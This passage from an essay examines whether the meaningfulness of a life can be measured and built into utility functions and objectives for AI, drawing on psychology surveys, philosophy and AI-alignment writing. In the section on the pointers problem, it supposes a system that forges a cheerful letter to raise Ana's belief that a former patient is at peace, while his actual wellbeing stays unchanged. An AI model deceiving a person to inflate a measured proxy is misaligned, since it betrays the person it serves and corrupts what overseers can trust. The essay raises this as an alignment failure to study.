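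White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, added questions about purpose. They recruited 625 people aged 16 to 80 through a German online panel and analysed 3,057 episodes in which people were doing only one thing. They gave each episode a pleasure score, which was the average of the good feelings minus the average of the bad ones, such as frustration. They also gave it a reward score based on six other items. Three covered whether the activity was worthwhile and meaningful, useful to other people, or helpful for achieving important goals. The other three covered how focused, engaged and competent the person felt, so reward is broader than meaning.

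The two scores differed in much the way Dolan's view would predict. Work was the only common activity that people found significantly more rewarding than time with their children, though they found it significantly less pleasant. They found watching television more pleasant than time with their children but less rewarding. The type of activity explained 23% of the variation in reward and 7% of the variation in pleasure. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a job by how much purpose they are likely to feel in total, because the choice of activity seems to matter more for reward than for pleasure.

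It is less clear that White and Dolan measured a feeling. They described the reward items as measuring thoughts, and someone who agrees the next day that an episode was meaningful may be judging it rather than remembering how it felt. They also acknowledged that people might call an unpleasant activity rewarding to justify the time they spent on it.

Adding up experience over time didn't improve the results either. Pleasure alone explained 39% of the variation in how satisfied people were with an episode, and reward explained another 7%. When White and Dolan weighted both scores by the length of the episode (using logarithms, because a few episodes were very long), pleasure explained 34% and reward added only 1%. Duration neglect may account for this, since people judged their satisfaction after the event, but if so, satisfaction ratings can't be used to confirm the formula.

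Another problem is where to put the zero point. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pleasure has a natural zero, just as water can feel neither hot nor cold. A neutral amount of purpose is harder to define. White and Dolan's reward items ran from 0 to 6, so no episode could lower the total. On that scale, eight hours rated 1 total 8, which is more than a single hour rated 6. But if the neutral point is 1, the eight hours add nothing and the single hour adds 5.

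### Two days at the hospice

Suppose someone solves these problems and gives Ana a scale of felt purpose, where 0 is neutral and hours that feel pointless are negative. On Monday she helps patients with meals and letters, and each of the eight hours feels mildly worthwhile, at +2, for a total of 16. On Tuesday she spends seven hours on the telephone, which feels slightly pointless, at −1 per hour. Then she spends an hour at +6 with a dying patient and his son, who have not spoken to each other for 20 years. Tuesday's total is 7 × (−1) + 6 = −1. According to the formula, Monday was a much better day for felt purpose, but Ana may still say that Tuesday was more meaningful.

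The formula's defenders could reply that Ana is making the same mistake as the people in the cold-water experiment. Tuesday's peak and end are both +6, so it averages 6 under the peak–end rule, while Monday averages 2. They could also say that the ratings need converting before they are added. If the other ratings stay as they are, Tuesday beats Monday as long as the hour at +6 is worth more than 23, which is the total for eleven and a half hours at +2. That doesn't seem absurd, since Ana might willingly do a day and a half of mildly worthwhile work for the sake of that hour.

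So these two totals don't refute the view. A case in which the ratings stay the same and only the story changes is harder to answer. In one version, Ana spent her seven hours on the telephone looking for the son, and the calls felt pointless because she kept reaching the wrong people. In the other, she spent them arguing about an invoice, and the son happened to visit that afternoon. Both versions have seven hours at −1 and one at +6, so their totals are the same however we convert the numbers. But in the first version the tedious calls made the reunion possible, so Ana could reasonably find that day more meaningful.

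### When later events change what earlier ones meant

The philosopher David Velleman (1991) made this objection about whole lives in *Well-Being and Time*. He asked how good a life is for the person who lives it, rather than how meaningful it feels, but his answer depends on what events mean within that life.

Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and early setbacks, then improves and ends in a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into a miserable old age. If the two lives contain exactly the same moments of well-being in a different order, the formula gives them the same value, but Velleman thinks most people would say the improving life was better.

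Velleman doubts that people simply imagine success feeling better, or misery worse, to an adult than to a child, because they would probably give the upward trend itself as their reason. He also finds it odd that, if experience were added up, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value that a life could end up with. After reading the first chapters of a biography, we don't usually think that its subject is already 15 years ahead.

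Michael Slote proposed that goods count for more when they come later in life. The value of a life could still be calculated by adding up its goods, with more weight given to later years. Velleman replies that people don't care about timing in itself. If a politician knew only that he would have ten successful years, he might not mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care if he learned that the later success would come after a long struggle, or that the early success would come before a collapse. Winning an election after years of effort also means something different from winning the lottery and retiring, even if both leave him equally well off from day to day.

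Velleman's example of two marriages shows the formula's difficulty most clearly. In one life, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the same ten unhappy years lead to a happy period in the same marriage. Suppose the person is equally well off at every corresponding moment. In the first life she regards the bad years as a dead loss, and in the second she sees them as the foundation of her happiness. Velleman thinks the second life may be better for this reason. But the curves of her well-being over time are identical, so no calculation based on the curve can distinguish the two lives, whatever weights it gives to different years.

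This directly challenges separability. The first ten years contribute something different depending on what comes next, but their instant utilities can't include that difference because the future hadn't happened yet. Velleman accepts that the challenge depends on an intuition some people don't share, and says he needs only the weaker claim that preferring the improving life is reasonable. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, also finds it plausible that upward lives are better, but argues that we need to know why before drawing conclusions about value. For example, if an upward life is better only because its struggles achieved something, then the achievement makes it better and the slope is only a sign of that achievement.

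### Ways to save the sum

One response is to score a life as the area under the curve plus a term for the life's overall shape. A bonus for rising trends would be easy to compute and would give Velleman's improving life the higher score, but it wouldn't distinguish the marriages, since their trends are the same. For those, the extra term would have to depend on which efforts led to which results, and someone would have to write rules for deciding when a bad decade has been redeemed, because a hedonimeter can't supply them.

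Adding a term also implies that enough pleasant afternoons could make up for any failure in the larger story. Velleman suggests that some failures can't be made up for in this way. If he is right, adding the two parts is a mistake. Ana had the same kind of preference earlier, when she put meaning strictly above comfort and so violated the continuity axiom.

Another response is to treat the later judgement as one more experience. Kahneman and colleagues already allow an outcome to have separate parts, such as a safari in Kenya and the later occasions when the traveller shows slides and tells stories about it. Similarly, someone who considers her first marriage a waste will probably feel regret from time to time, while someone whose marriage recovered may feel proud of having persevered. These feelings belong on the curve at the times they occur, so the two lives would have different curves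 and the formula could rank the second higher.

This is a good reply for many real lives, because people do think about their past. But it may give their judgements the wrong weight. Suppose Ana looks back in December and spends ten minutes at +6 realising that her whole year was worthwhile. Those ten minutes add one point to her total, half as much as an ordinary hour at +2. Her judgement is about a year, but the formula counts only the minutes she spends making it. If she dies in November, she never makes the judgement, and nothing is added to her total. Someone who thinks meaning is entirely a matter of experience can accept these results, but they are harder to accept for someone who thinks Ana discovered something in December about the preceding months.

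In *A new well-being atomism* (2022), Hersch and Weltman defend the moment-by-moment approach, arguing that the value of a life for the person living it depends solely on the value of each of its moments. They use the philosopher Jason Raibley's definition of atomism, under which the value of moments is more basic than the value of longer periods, a moment's value depends only on what is true at that moment, and the order of the moments makes no difference.

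Someone wanting to keep the sum could drop the second part. The bad years of the marriage would then have been better if the marriage later recovered, and adding up the moments would give the second life a higher total. But no instrument could measure how good a moment was while it was happening, because that would depend on the future. Velleman also finds the idea counterintuitive. When someone who grew up in poverty later achieves what he had hoped for, we may say that his adult life made up for his childhood, but we don't say that his childhood wasn't so bad after all.

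### Happy lives and meaningful lives

Surveys can show how closely meaning and good feeling go together in ordinary lives, which philosophers' examples can't. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (2013), Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues surveyed 397 adults three times over a month. Participants rated how happy they were and how meaningful their lives were, deciding for themselves what those words meant. The two ratings were closely correlated, at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another.

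To find how happiness and meaning differ, the researchers calculated how each was related to people's other answers after controlling for the other rating. A value near zero in the right-hand column below means that an answer had almost no relation to meaning after controlling for happiness.

| | Happiness, controlling for meaning | Meaning, controlling for happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
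| Finding life a struggle | −0.43 | 0.08 |
| Being healthy | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Share of time feeling good | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Share of time feeling bad | −0.59 | 0.04 |
| Share of time feeling bored | −0.20 | −0.22 |

The share of time that people feel good is a crude measure of the area under the pleasure curve. It was strongly related to happiness but hardly at all to the part of meaning that happiness didn't explain. People who reported more worry, stress and anxiety tended to be less happy but to find their lives more meaningful, as did people who thought more about the past and the future. If these results are right, a machine that maximised pleasant hours could leave out much of what people mean by a meaningful life.

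Baumeister and colleagues suggest that happiness belongs mainly to the present, whereas meaning connects events across time. Their example is a wedding, which someone could describe as saying some words in a church or as making a lifelong commitment to love. The second description covers a longer period and has more meaning. Their view fits well with Velleman's objection, but the survey can't show that connecting events across time makes a life meaningful, because people with demanding jobs or several children may just have more to plan and worry about.

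The researchers called their results tentative. They had calculated many correlations, some of which would look significant by chance, and they left out a few that made little sense to them. The magazine The Psychologist added that the findings were specific to North America.

The survey is also better evidence about pleasure than about Dolan's version of the view. Baumeister and colleagues asked how often people felt good, bad or bored, but the results above don't include how often they felt that what they were doing had a purpose. Boredom comes closest, and it was related to meaning even after controlling for happiness, as Dolan might expect. The questions about meaning also asked people to consider their lives in general, so the remembering self answered them. A better test would record felt purpose over several months and compare each person's total with their verdict on the period. If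 the two differed, researchers would still have to decide whether the person had misremembered or the total had left something out.

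## The view that outward signs are good enough

Researchers may be able to measure how meaningful Ana's year was without first settling whether her memory or the running total is right. Scientists often measure things before they understand them. Instrument makers were making sealed thermometers by the 1650s, but physicists were still arguing in 1800 about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion.

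We can't see temperature, so we infer it from the height of a column of mercury. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a quantity that we infer with a model but never observe directly. On the practical view, felt meaning is another latent variable, and we can infer it from survey answers, behaviour and brain activity.

Any one of these correlates can mislead. Ana may call her work meaningful because her manager will read the survey, and she may stay in the job because she has a mortgage. But if she has also turned down a better-paid post, and her friends complain that she talks about her patients all weekend, it is hard to explain all of this unless she finds the work meaningful.

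Ana's employer can use the outward signs without being certain that her year is meaningful. In her utility function, a meaningful year scored 1 and a comfortable one 0.6. If the signs make him 80% confident that she is having a meaningful year, and he thinks it is otherwise merely comfortable, the year's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Whether that estimate is good enough depends on what he wants to use it for.

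### The Meaning in Life Questionnaire

Psychologists usually measure meaning by asking people about it. In *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006) set out to replace older questionnaires that mixed meaning with mood by including statements such as "I feel really good about my life". In one study, scores on the most popular of these, the Purpose in Life Test, had a correlation of −0.78 with negative feelings. A researcher who used it to show that people with meaningful lives are happier might have measured happiness twice.

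Steger and colleagues wrote 83 statements, discarded those that were unclear or mentioned feelings, and used the answers of about 300 students to cut the rest to ten. Five measure the presence of meaning, and five measure the search for it. CIC's *Meaning in Life Questionnaire* reproduces the presence statements, which include "My life has a clear sense of purpose" and "My life has no clear purpose". The search statements include "I am searching for meaning in my life".

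People rate each statement from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). Suppose Ana gives the four positive presence statements 6, 6, 7 and 5, and gives "My life has no clear purpose" a 2. The last answer counts as 8 − 2 = 6, because disagreeing with that statement indicates more meaning. Her total is 30 out of 35. The students in the original studies averaged about 24. EMERGE, a collection of survey measures, uses the average answer instead of the total, so Ana would score 6.

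A score of 4 on any statement means "can't say true or false". Someone who answers 4 throughout gets 20, the middle of the scale. That person might have a moderately meaningful life, or might have no idea how meaningful it is. Ana had the same problem earlier, when it was unclear whether she could compare comfort with meaning at all. The questionnaire turns this kind of uncertainty into a number, and a utility function that uses the number counts it as a middling amount of meaning.

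The search score is harder to use, because it is not obvious whether a machine should try to raise it or lower it. Students who searched more for meaning tended to be more depressed (a correlation of 0.36), but Steger and colleagues point out that someone like Gandhi may keep searching while already living with deep purpose.

The presence scores are fairly reliable. The five answers agree well with one another, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure of consistency that can reach 1. When 70 students took the questionnaire twice, a month apart, the correlation between their two scores was 0.70. Scores varied between students by a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which implies that one student's score would typically move by around 4 points in a month. Averaged over 100 students, these changes would shift the result by only about 0.4 points. Some students' sense of meaning probably did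 change during the month, but the questionnaire seems much better suited to comparing large groups than to deciding whether Ana should change jobs.

It also measures something other than mood. Presence correlated at 0.46 with life satisfaction and −0.48 with depression, so it shared less than a quarter of its variation with either. It was almost unrelated to people's need for social approval, which is some evidence that they weren't just giving the respectable answer.

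Steger and colleagues deliberately designed the questionnaire to let people apply their own idea of meaning, because older questionnaires had built in values such as excitement and responsibility, and people who didn't share them would score badly. But this means two people with the same score may have different things in mind, which matters when comparing people. Because the statements are about life as a whole, Ana's answers also may not reflect the difference between a day with a dying patient and a day of paperwork.

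### One question for a whole country

Governments need a shorter measure. Since April 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). It tested the wording in interviews to find out how people understood the question.

This question is about activities, so someone can score high on it and low on the questionnaire, or the reverse, without making a mistake. Ana could give her hospice work a 9 and still disagree that she has discovered a satisfying purpose. Someone with a firm religious purpose who is too ill to do much might agree with that statement but give their activities a low score.

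According to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026), 3.9% of adults gave low answers to the worthwhile question in the last three months of 2025. That share had not changed significantly in five years, although fewer people reported low life satisfaction, low happiness or high anxiety than in late 2020. ONS warns that the comparison begins during the pandemic, when people were unusually unhappy. Still, the worthwhile question seems to measure something that the others don't, or at least its answers seem to change less in response to the same events.

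According to *Well-being*, a government page on the results, nobody may answer these questions on another person's behalf. A relative could report Ana's job or age, but not how worthwhile she finds her life.

What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *What matters for our sense of purpose?* (2021) calls the question of whether people feel that what they do is worthwhile "perhaps the question we know least about" of the four that ONS asks about personal well-being. ONS left it out of its short set of headline measures in September 2026, which summarised individual well-being by life satisfaction, health and whether young people were in work or education.

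### What people do

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI systems by their effects on people's lives. Surveys are slow and expensive, which makes it hard for a machine to respond to them, so the paper combines survey answers with signs that organisations can track continuously. For meaning and related goods, these signs include community service and participation in religious or contemplative practices.

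Behaviour has an advantage over ticking a 9 on a questionnaire because it can cost people money. The men who built Lego figures gave up money when they stopped early, and Ana gives up £5,000 a year if she turns down a better-paid post.

But people do the same thing for many reasons. The ONS put the rate of volunteering at 33.1% in April 2026, and some of those volunteers presumably wanted to improve their CVs. Staying in a job is even harder to interpret. Ashraf and colleagues found that office workers became more likely to leave after being invited to a workshop on finding their purpose. An employer who treated low turnover as a sign of meaning would have counted the workshop as a failure, although some workers may have left to find more meaningful work. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that sickness absence and the use of support services are similarly ambiguous, because they can rise when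 people are doing worse or when people have better access to help.

Heart monitors and skin sensors could track Ana minute by minute, but they mostly indicate how aroused or tense she is. Her heart might race just as fast while she argues about an invoice as it does while a dying patient talks to his son.

### Effects, causes and parts

Only some of the signs so far are effects of meaning. If Ana's work feels meaningful, she is more likely to say so in a survey and to turn down other jobs. An effect misleads when something else produces it, such as pressure from a manager reading over her shoulder. Changing an effect also doesn't change the feeling behind it, so if her employer edited her answer from 4 to 9, her year would be no more meaningful.

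Other signs are causes of meaningfulness. Time with patients may be one for Ana, and her employer can record it without asking her. Unlike editing a survey answer, giving her more time with patients might make her work more meaningful. But a cause is misleading as a sign when it doesn't have its usual effect, perhaps because Ana is exhausted or the patients' families don't want her there. Also, something that makes work meaningful for most nurses may not do so for Ana.

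A sign can also be a part of meaning. Steger and colleagues define meaning in life as both the sense that people make of their existence and the significance they feel it has. If they are right, a feeling of significance is part of the goal, and raising it achieves at least part of that goal. But a function that counted only significance would give Ana the highest score if she felt that her work mattered enormously, even if she couldn't make sense of her life. People who define meaning differently will also disagree about which signs are part of it.

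People who find life meaningful may have more energy for volunteering, volunteering may make their lives more meaningful, and some people would say that helping others is what a meaningful life consists of. Surveys alone can't separate these possibilities. What Works Centre for Wellbeing lists factors associated with finding life worthwhile, such as being younger than 45 or older than 55, but warns that in most cases its analysis can't establish causes. A designer who uses such a list to decide what to change is guessing that the changes would make life more meaningful.

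If researchers offered volunteering places by lottery and the winners later found their lives more worthwhile than the losers did, volunteering would probably be a cause of meaningfulness. No experiment could show that it was part of meaningfulness, because that depends on what "meaningful" means.

### Checking signs against other signs

Psychologists validate a questionnaire by showing that it measures what it should. Steger and colleagues measured each trait in two ways. Seventy students rated themselves, and 252 friends and relatives rated the students. If the questionnaire measures meaning, a friend's rating of how meaningful Ana finds her life should match Ana's own rating of meaning better than it matches her ratings of her self-esteem or optimism.

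A questionnaire that produced random scores would fail this test, and so would one that measured only cheerfulness. *Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, a short research summary by Steger, Frazier and colleagues, lists agreement among informants as one of the questionnaire's strengths.

However, Steger and colleagues told the friends to answer as they thought the student would. The friends were predicting one sign of meaning, the student's own answers, from other signs, such as what the student had told them over lunch. Even without that instruction, they would have had only such signs to use, because they couldn't observe the student's experience.

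Researchers can check a measure of experience only against other measures. They can compare a survey answer with a diary, the diary with behaviour, and the behaviour with a brain scan, but they can't compare any of these with the experience itself. They would like to use brain scans to find out whether people's reports are accurate, but they accept the scans because the scans match those reports.

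Checking the signs against each other is circular, but agreement between them does rule out errors that affect only one. If Ana exaggerated on Tuesday because her manager was in the room, her private diary should show it. But agreement can't rule out an error that affects all the signs together. Suppose everyone in Ana's town regards hospice work as the most meaningful job there is. Ana may repeat this in surveys and in her diary, her friends may believe it, and she may stay for years because leaving would be embarrassing. The signs would agree almost perfectly even if she felt very little meaning in the work.

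### A brain signature for pain

The best evidence that researchers can make progress within the circle comes from research on pain. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Tor Wager and colleagues looked for a pattern of brain activity that would show how much pain someone was in. They applied heat to 20 people in a brain scanner, asked how much it hurt, and used machine learning to find the pattern that best predicted the answers. The resulting pattern gives each point in the brain a weight. To score a new scan, a computer multiplies the activity at each point by its weight and adds up the results.

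Wager and colleagues tested the same weights on new people. Among 33 of them, the pattern detected painful heat 93% of the time and correctly ruled out harmless warmth equally often. They also tested it on 40 people who looked at pictures of their former partners in the scanner after a recent, painful break-up. When they used the pattern to choose which of two scans showed more physical pain, it correctly picked the heat scan over the former-partner scan 95% of the time. In a final group of 21, an opioid painkiller substantially weakened the pattern.

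This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires. The researchers could increase the pain with more heat and reduce it with a drug, and the signature changed accordingly. It also worked on people whose reports weren't used to build it.

Later studies found cases where the signature did not match the pain people reported. In 2015, Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues asked people to imagine that the heat on their skin was more harmful or more pleasant than it was. This changed how much pain they reported but not the signature. In 2018, Matthias Zunhammer, Ulrike Bingel and Wager combined 20 brain-imaging studies of placebos, with 603 participants. The placebos reduced reported pain moderately but hardly affected the signature.

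Woo and colleagues accepted people's reports that the placebos had relieved their pain. They found that a different brain pathway accounted for the effect of imagination, and concluded that the signature captures only some of what makes up pain. Someone who took the signature to be a pain meter would have to say instead that the placebos hadn't relieved much pain and that people only thought they had. The first interpretation seems better, since someone who sincerely feels less pain is in less pain. But it still relies on people's reports to determine how much pain they are in, even after ten minutes in a scanner and with a very good signature.

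Nothing comparable seems to exist for meaning. In 2019, Laetitia Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues compared the resting brain activity of 942 adults with their questionnaire answers, and found that people who reported more meaning tended to have different patterns of connection between brain networks. Because the study compared different people at rest, it can't show that Ana's work felt meaningful on Tuesday afternoon. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI and human flourishing, describes neuroscientists as making progress towards defining flourishing by brain states that support "meaning-making". That research is still some way from producing a working instrument.

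A brain-scan measure of meaningfulness would be hard to build even with better scanners. Wager and colleagues could vary the heat, but meaning has no obvious physical quantity to vary. A scan taken during Ana's telephone calls on Tuesday would not have captured the reunion that made them meaningful.

### How thermometers got better

A defender of outward signs can reply that the circle is normal in the early stages of a science. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists dealt with it. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature at each point, but to find that they needed a thermometer they could trust.

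People accepted the earliest temperature instruments partly because they rose and fell when things felt warmer and colder. Later, people used the instruments to correct touch. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, and people came to trust that reading over touch.

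In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any of them was correct, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, so he preferred them. Lord Kelvin and others later connected the scale to a theory of heat. Chang argues that scientists can start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original with the better one.

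Research on meaning has begun to look a little like this. Psychologists used the Purpose in Life Test for decades, noticed that it partly measured mood, and wrote a better questionnaire. Their idea of meaning became more precise because they had to decide that feeling good wasn't part of it. They may later correct particular kinds of report. If people rate their lives as more meaningful on sunny days, for example, researchers can subtract the effect of the weather.

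But there are two reasons to expect this process to work less well for meaning than it did for temperature. Regnault's test was demanding because separate instruments made of glass and metal would be unlikely to agree unless they responded to the same thing. Two questionnaires can agree just because the same person, wanting to look purposeful, filled in both. And the study of meaning has no equivalent yet of Kelvin's theory, which gave physicists a reason to prefer one scale that didn't depend on any particular instrument.

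The other reason is that we no longer care whether a thermometer matches how warm something feels. When the two disagreed, physicists could disregard the feeling because they had become interested in something else. But if the goal is Ana's sense of meaning, the feeling is what we need to measure. A refined instrument could reasonably correct her memory of March, or her habit of never giving anything a 10. However, if it gave her year a high score while she sincerely felt, day after day, that it was pointless, it would not be measuring her sense of meaning.

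### From signs to objectives for AI systems

Some researchers already include signs of meaning in tests and objectives for AI. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) scored 28 language models with a 1,229-question test covering seven dimensions of a good life, including meaning and purpose. Most of the team worked for Gloo, a technology company, or Valkyrie Intelligence.

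A model's score for meaning combines three numbers. The first is its percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice philosophy questions, such as what morality requires according to Kant. The second is a grade for its advice to imaginary users, who might say they have looked for their purpose and not found it. The third is a grade for how well it deals with meaning when the subject comes up in its answers to other kinds of question, such as those about money or health.

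Other language models grade each piece of advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it. A "yes" to whether it would deepen the user's sense of meaning, direction or purpose adds one point. Following at least three-quarters of the principles of the relevant dimension adds five, being concise adds a quarter of a point, and promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100. Hilliard and colleagues convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the point for deepening meaning becomes about 3.

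They then take the geometric mean of the three numbers, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. This penalises a model that does badly on any of them. These are some of the results:

| | Philosophy questions | Advice on meaning | Meaning in other advice | Overall meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68 | 71 | 62 | 67 |
| o3 | 68 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 64 | 57 | 50 |
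| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Average of all models | 49 | 58 | 62 | 56 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score for meaning, but no model came near 90, the somewhat arbitrary threshold that Hilliard and colleagues set for strong performance. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But a higher score might not mean better advice. The graders rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's advice on meaning above o3's, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo is by far the oldest of the four models. Its overall score for meaning was 16 points lower than o3's, mostly because it scored lower on knowledge of philosophy.

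Knowing what Kant thought is at most a remote cause of Ana's sense of meaning, not an effect or a part of it. The advice is closer to the goal, but its grade is one language model's prediction of how another model's words would affect an imaginary person. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare the graders with human experts. They acknowledge that their test doesn't follow people over time, which would be necessary to find out whether they flourish after taking a model's advice.

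Ruan and colleagues go further and propose an objective function. It starts with a weighted sum of six kinds of well-being:

*F* = *ω*₁*PW* + *ω*₂*EW* + *ω*₃*FW* + *ω*₄*RW* + *ω*₅*SW* + *ω*₆*PLW*

The terms stand for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and the weights add up to 1. Meaning comes under spiritual well-being, together with hope, moral orientation and a connection to something larger than oneself. An AI system would then maximise

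*R* = *αΠ* + *βF*

where *Π* is whatever it maximises at present, such as profit or engagement, and *α* and *β* determine how much each part counts. As AI makes goods more abundant, Ruan and colleagues want *β* to approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the main objective.

The formula leaves most of the difficult choices open. Ruan and colleagues say that the weights should reflect society's preferences, and that nobody has yet calibrated them. Even if *β* moves towards 1, profit could still outweigh everything else if it is measured in pounds, flourishing is a score out of 100 and *α* stays the same.

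A weighted sum also allows a gain in one good to make up for a loss in another. Suppose all six weights are equal, and a new AI system at the hospice raises the staff's financial well-being by 12 points while lowering their spiritual well-being by 6. Then *F* rises by (12 − 6) ÷ 6 = 1 point, and the system counts as an improvement.

Ruan and colleagues anticipate this. They would normally approve a system only if no important dimension fell below an agreed threshold, no group suffered an unacceptable loss, the result held up under different weights, and the system did at least as well as the available alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a company uses AI to increase output by 15% and reduce errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy and find their work less meaningful. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

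These safeguards are sensible, but they protect whole dimensions of well-being, and meaning is only one part of the spiritual dimension. If staff took up meditation and became more hopeful, their spiritual score could stay the same even as their work came to feel pointless. An evaluator would notice only by looking separately at the answers about meaning. Ruan and colleagues say their framework isn't a ready-made reward function and needs testing in real organisations first. It seems more useful as a checklist for people deciding whether to install a system than as something for the system to maximise.

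Laukkonen and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, share the aim of building AI that helps people flourish. But they warn against treating well-being as one quantity to maximise, and describe it instead as "a domain in which persons author their own lives". Part of their concern is that a score contains somebody's view of the good life, which the people being measured may never have agreed to. The flourishing benchmark is an example. Its designers added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension, partly because research links church involvement to flourishing, so a model that gives excellent advice could lose marks because the advice is secular.

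This objection would apply even if the signs were perfectly accurate. Ana might not want a machine to make her life more meaningful this year, because she is tired and would like an easy job. Laukkonen and colleagues would let her decide which goals the system pursues, including whether it should do as she asks in the moment or hold her to longer-term aims she has chosen. A designer who took that advice would have to stop choosing signs for Ana and find out what she considers a meaningful life.

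## The view that the function should refer to the person's own judgement

A designer who leaves the definition of meaningfulness to Ana is asking the system to find out what she means by it. People often give each other instructions like this. A man who asks a friend to buy a cake his mother will like may not know which cake that is, but the friend can ask her.

The system can't find out what Ana means only by watching what she picks. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objected that utility functions built from choices ignore the person's inner experience. He cites a test of self-control in which one tray holds five treats and another holds two, and children get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five and so get two, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their pointing would imply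 that they prefer fewer treats.

A black box is also little help in new situations. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, which did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Sotala points out that nobody could have arrived at this solution from the landowners' preference for owning the air without knowing why they had it. He suggests that values are concepts people form by grouping situations that rewarded them in the past, and that these concepts then come to feel good in themselves. If he is right, "meaningful work" is a concept in Ana's mind that the system has to find.

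### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this is hard even for an ideally rational person. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, she will rank that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If they show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, she will rank it low, and the AI may conclude that she wants genocides to go unreported.

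Wentworth models a person as maximising expected utility within their own causal model of the world. The person directly observes very little of what is in that model. They infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. So most of what they care about consists of latent variables in their own model.

The person also cares about the actual values of those variables, whatever he estimates them to be. Suppose Ana cares whether a former patient, now in another town, is at peace. A system could arrange visits, which would give the patient a 70% chance of peace and leave Ana 70% sure of it. Or it could forge a cheerful letter from him, which would leave her 95% sure while his actual chance stayed at 30%. If the system scored his actual peace as 1 and its absence as 0, the visits would have an expected score of 0.7 and the letter 0.3. A system that maximised Ana's estimate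 would score the letter at 0.95 and send it.

People can even care about variables they never estimate. Say Ana's utility is a sum, *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + …, with one term for the happiness of each person she cares about, including strangers. If a decision affects only the third person, she just has to compare *f*₃(*X*₃) under each option. She can choose well all her life without working out the total. But we can't learn from her choices how much she values the people they don't affect.

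In the examples so far, the system lacks information, but it is clear what information it lacks. That is no longer clear in Wentworth's next example, in which someone values the happiness of ghosts. He wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, this variable in his model corresponds to nothing outside it. Trees, by contrast, form a pattern in the world that even an alien could discover, since examining one tree helps to predict what the next will be like.

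The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things the person values may not appear in it.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't solve this problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might have made no sense to a premodern thinker.

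### When the variable is a feeling

Ghosts, like the souls in Tegmark's example, are a poor comparison for a feeling that Ana does have. While she is sitting with a patient, how meaningful the hour feels to her can hardly differ from how meaningful she thinks it feels.

But her utility function covers a whole year. In December she has to estimate how March felt, and when she chooses a job she has to estimate how a year that hasn't happened yet will feel. Even in the moment she might mistake exhaustion for pointlessness, and correct herself after a night's sleep. (Someone who thinks a feeling is whatever it seems to be would say that she wasn't wrong the first time.)

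A milder version of the ghost problem may also remain. Abram Demski gives the example of depression. Many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce each other, although people talk about it as one hidden condition. An AI with a detailed model of the cluster might have no variable for depression itself, though people would still want to be rid of it. "Meaningful" may also be a single word for several things that usually rise and fall together, such as feeling useful and being able to make sense of one's life. If a system could raise one by lowering the other, it would need to know which of them Ana meant, and she may never have had to decide.

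Deferring to a person's own judgement does not make other people's feelings any easier to measure. Ana wants her patients to find their last weeks meaningful, but she can judge this only from what they say and how they look. As Wentworth puts it, a smiling face may be a rictus grin. A system that defers to Ana about her patients leaves her with the same measurement problem.

### Whose beliefs should the system use?

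Ana thought there was a six-in-seven chance that the hospice job would be meaningful, which gave it an expected utility of about 0.86, against 0.6 for the comfortable job. Suppose a system uses data on thousands of nurses to estimate the chance at one half. If it combines her utilities with its own probability, it scores the hospice job at 0.5 and steers her towards the comfortable one, which is a mistake from Ana's point of view.

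Demski argues that the system should use a person's beliefs as well as her utilities because, according to her own beliefs, this maximises expected utility. An AI with a perfect copy of her utility function could still make plans that she had good reason to distrust if it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese.

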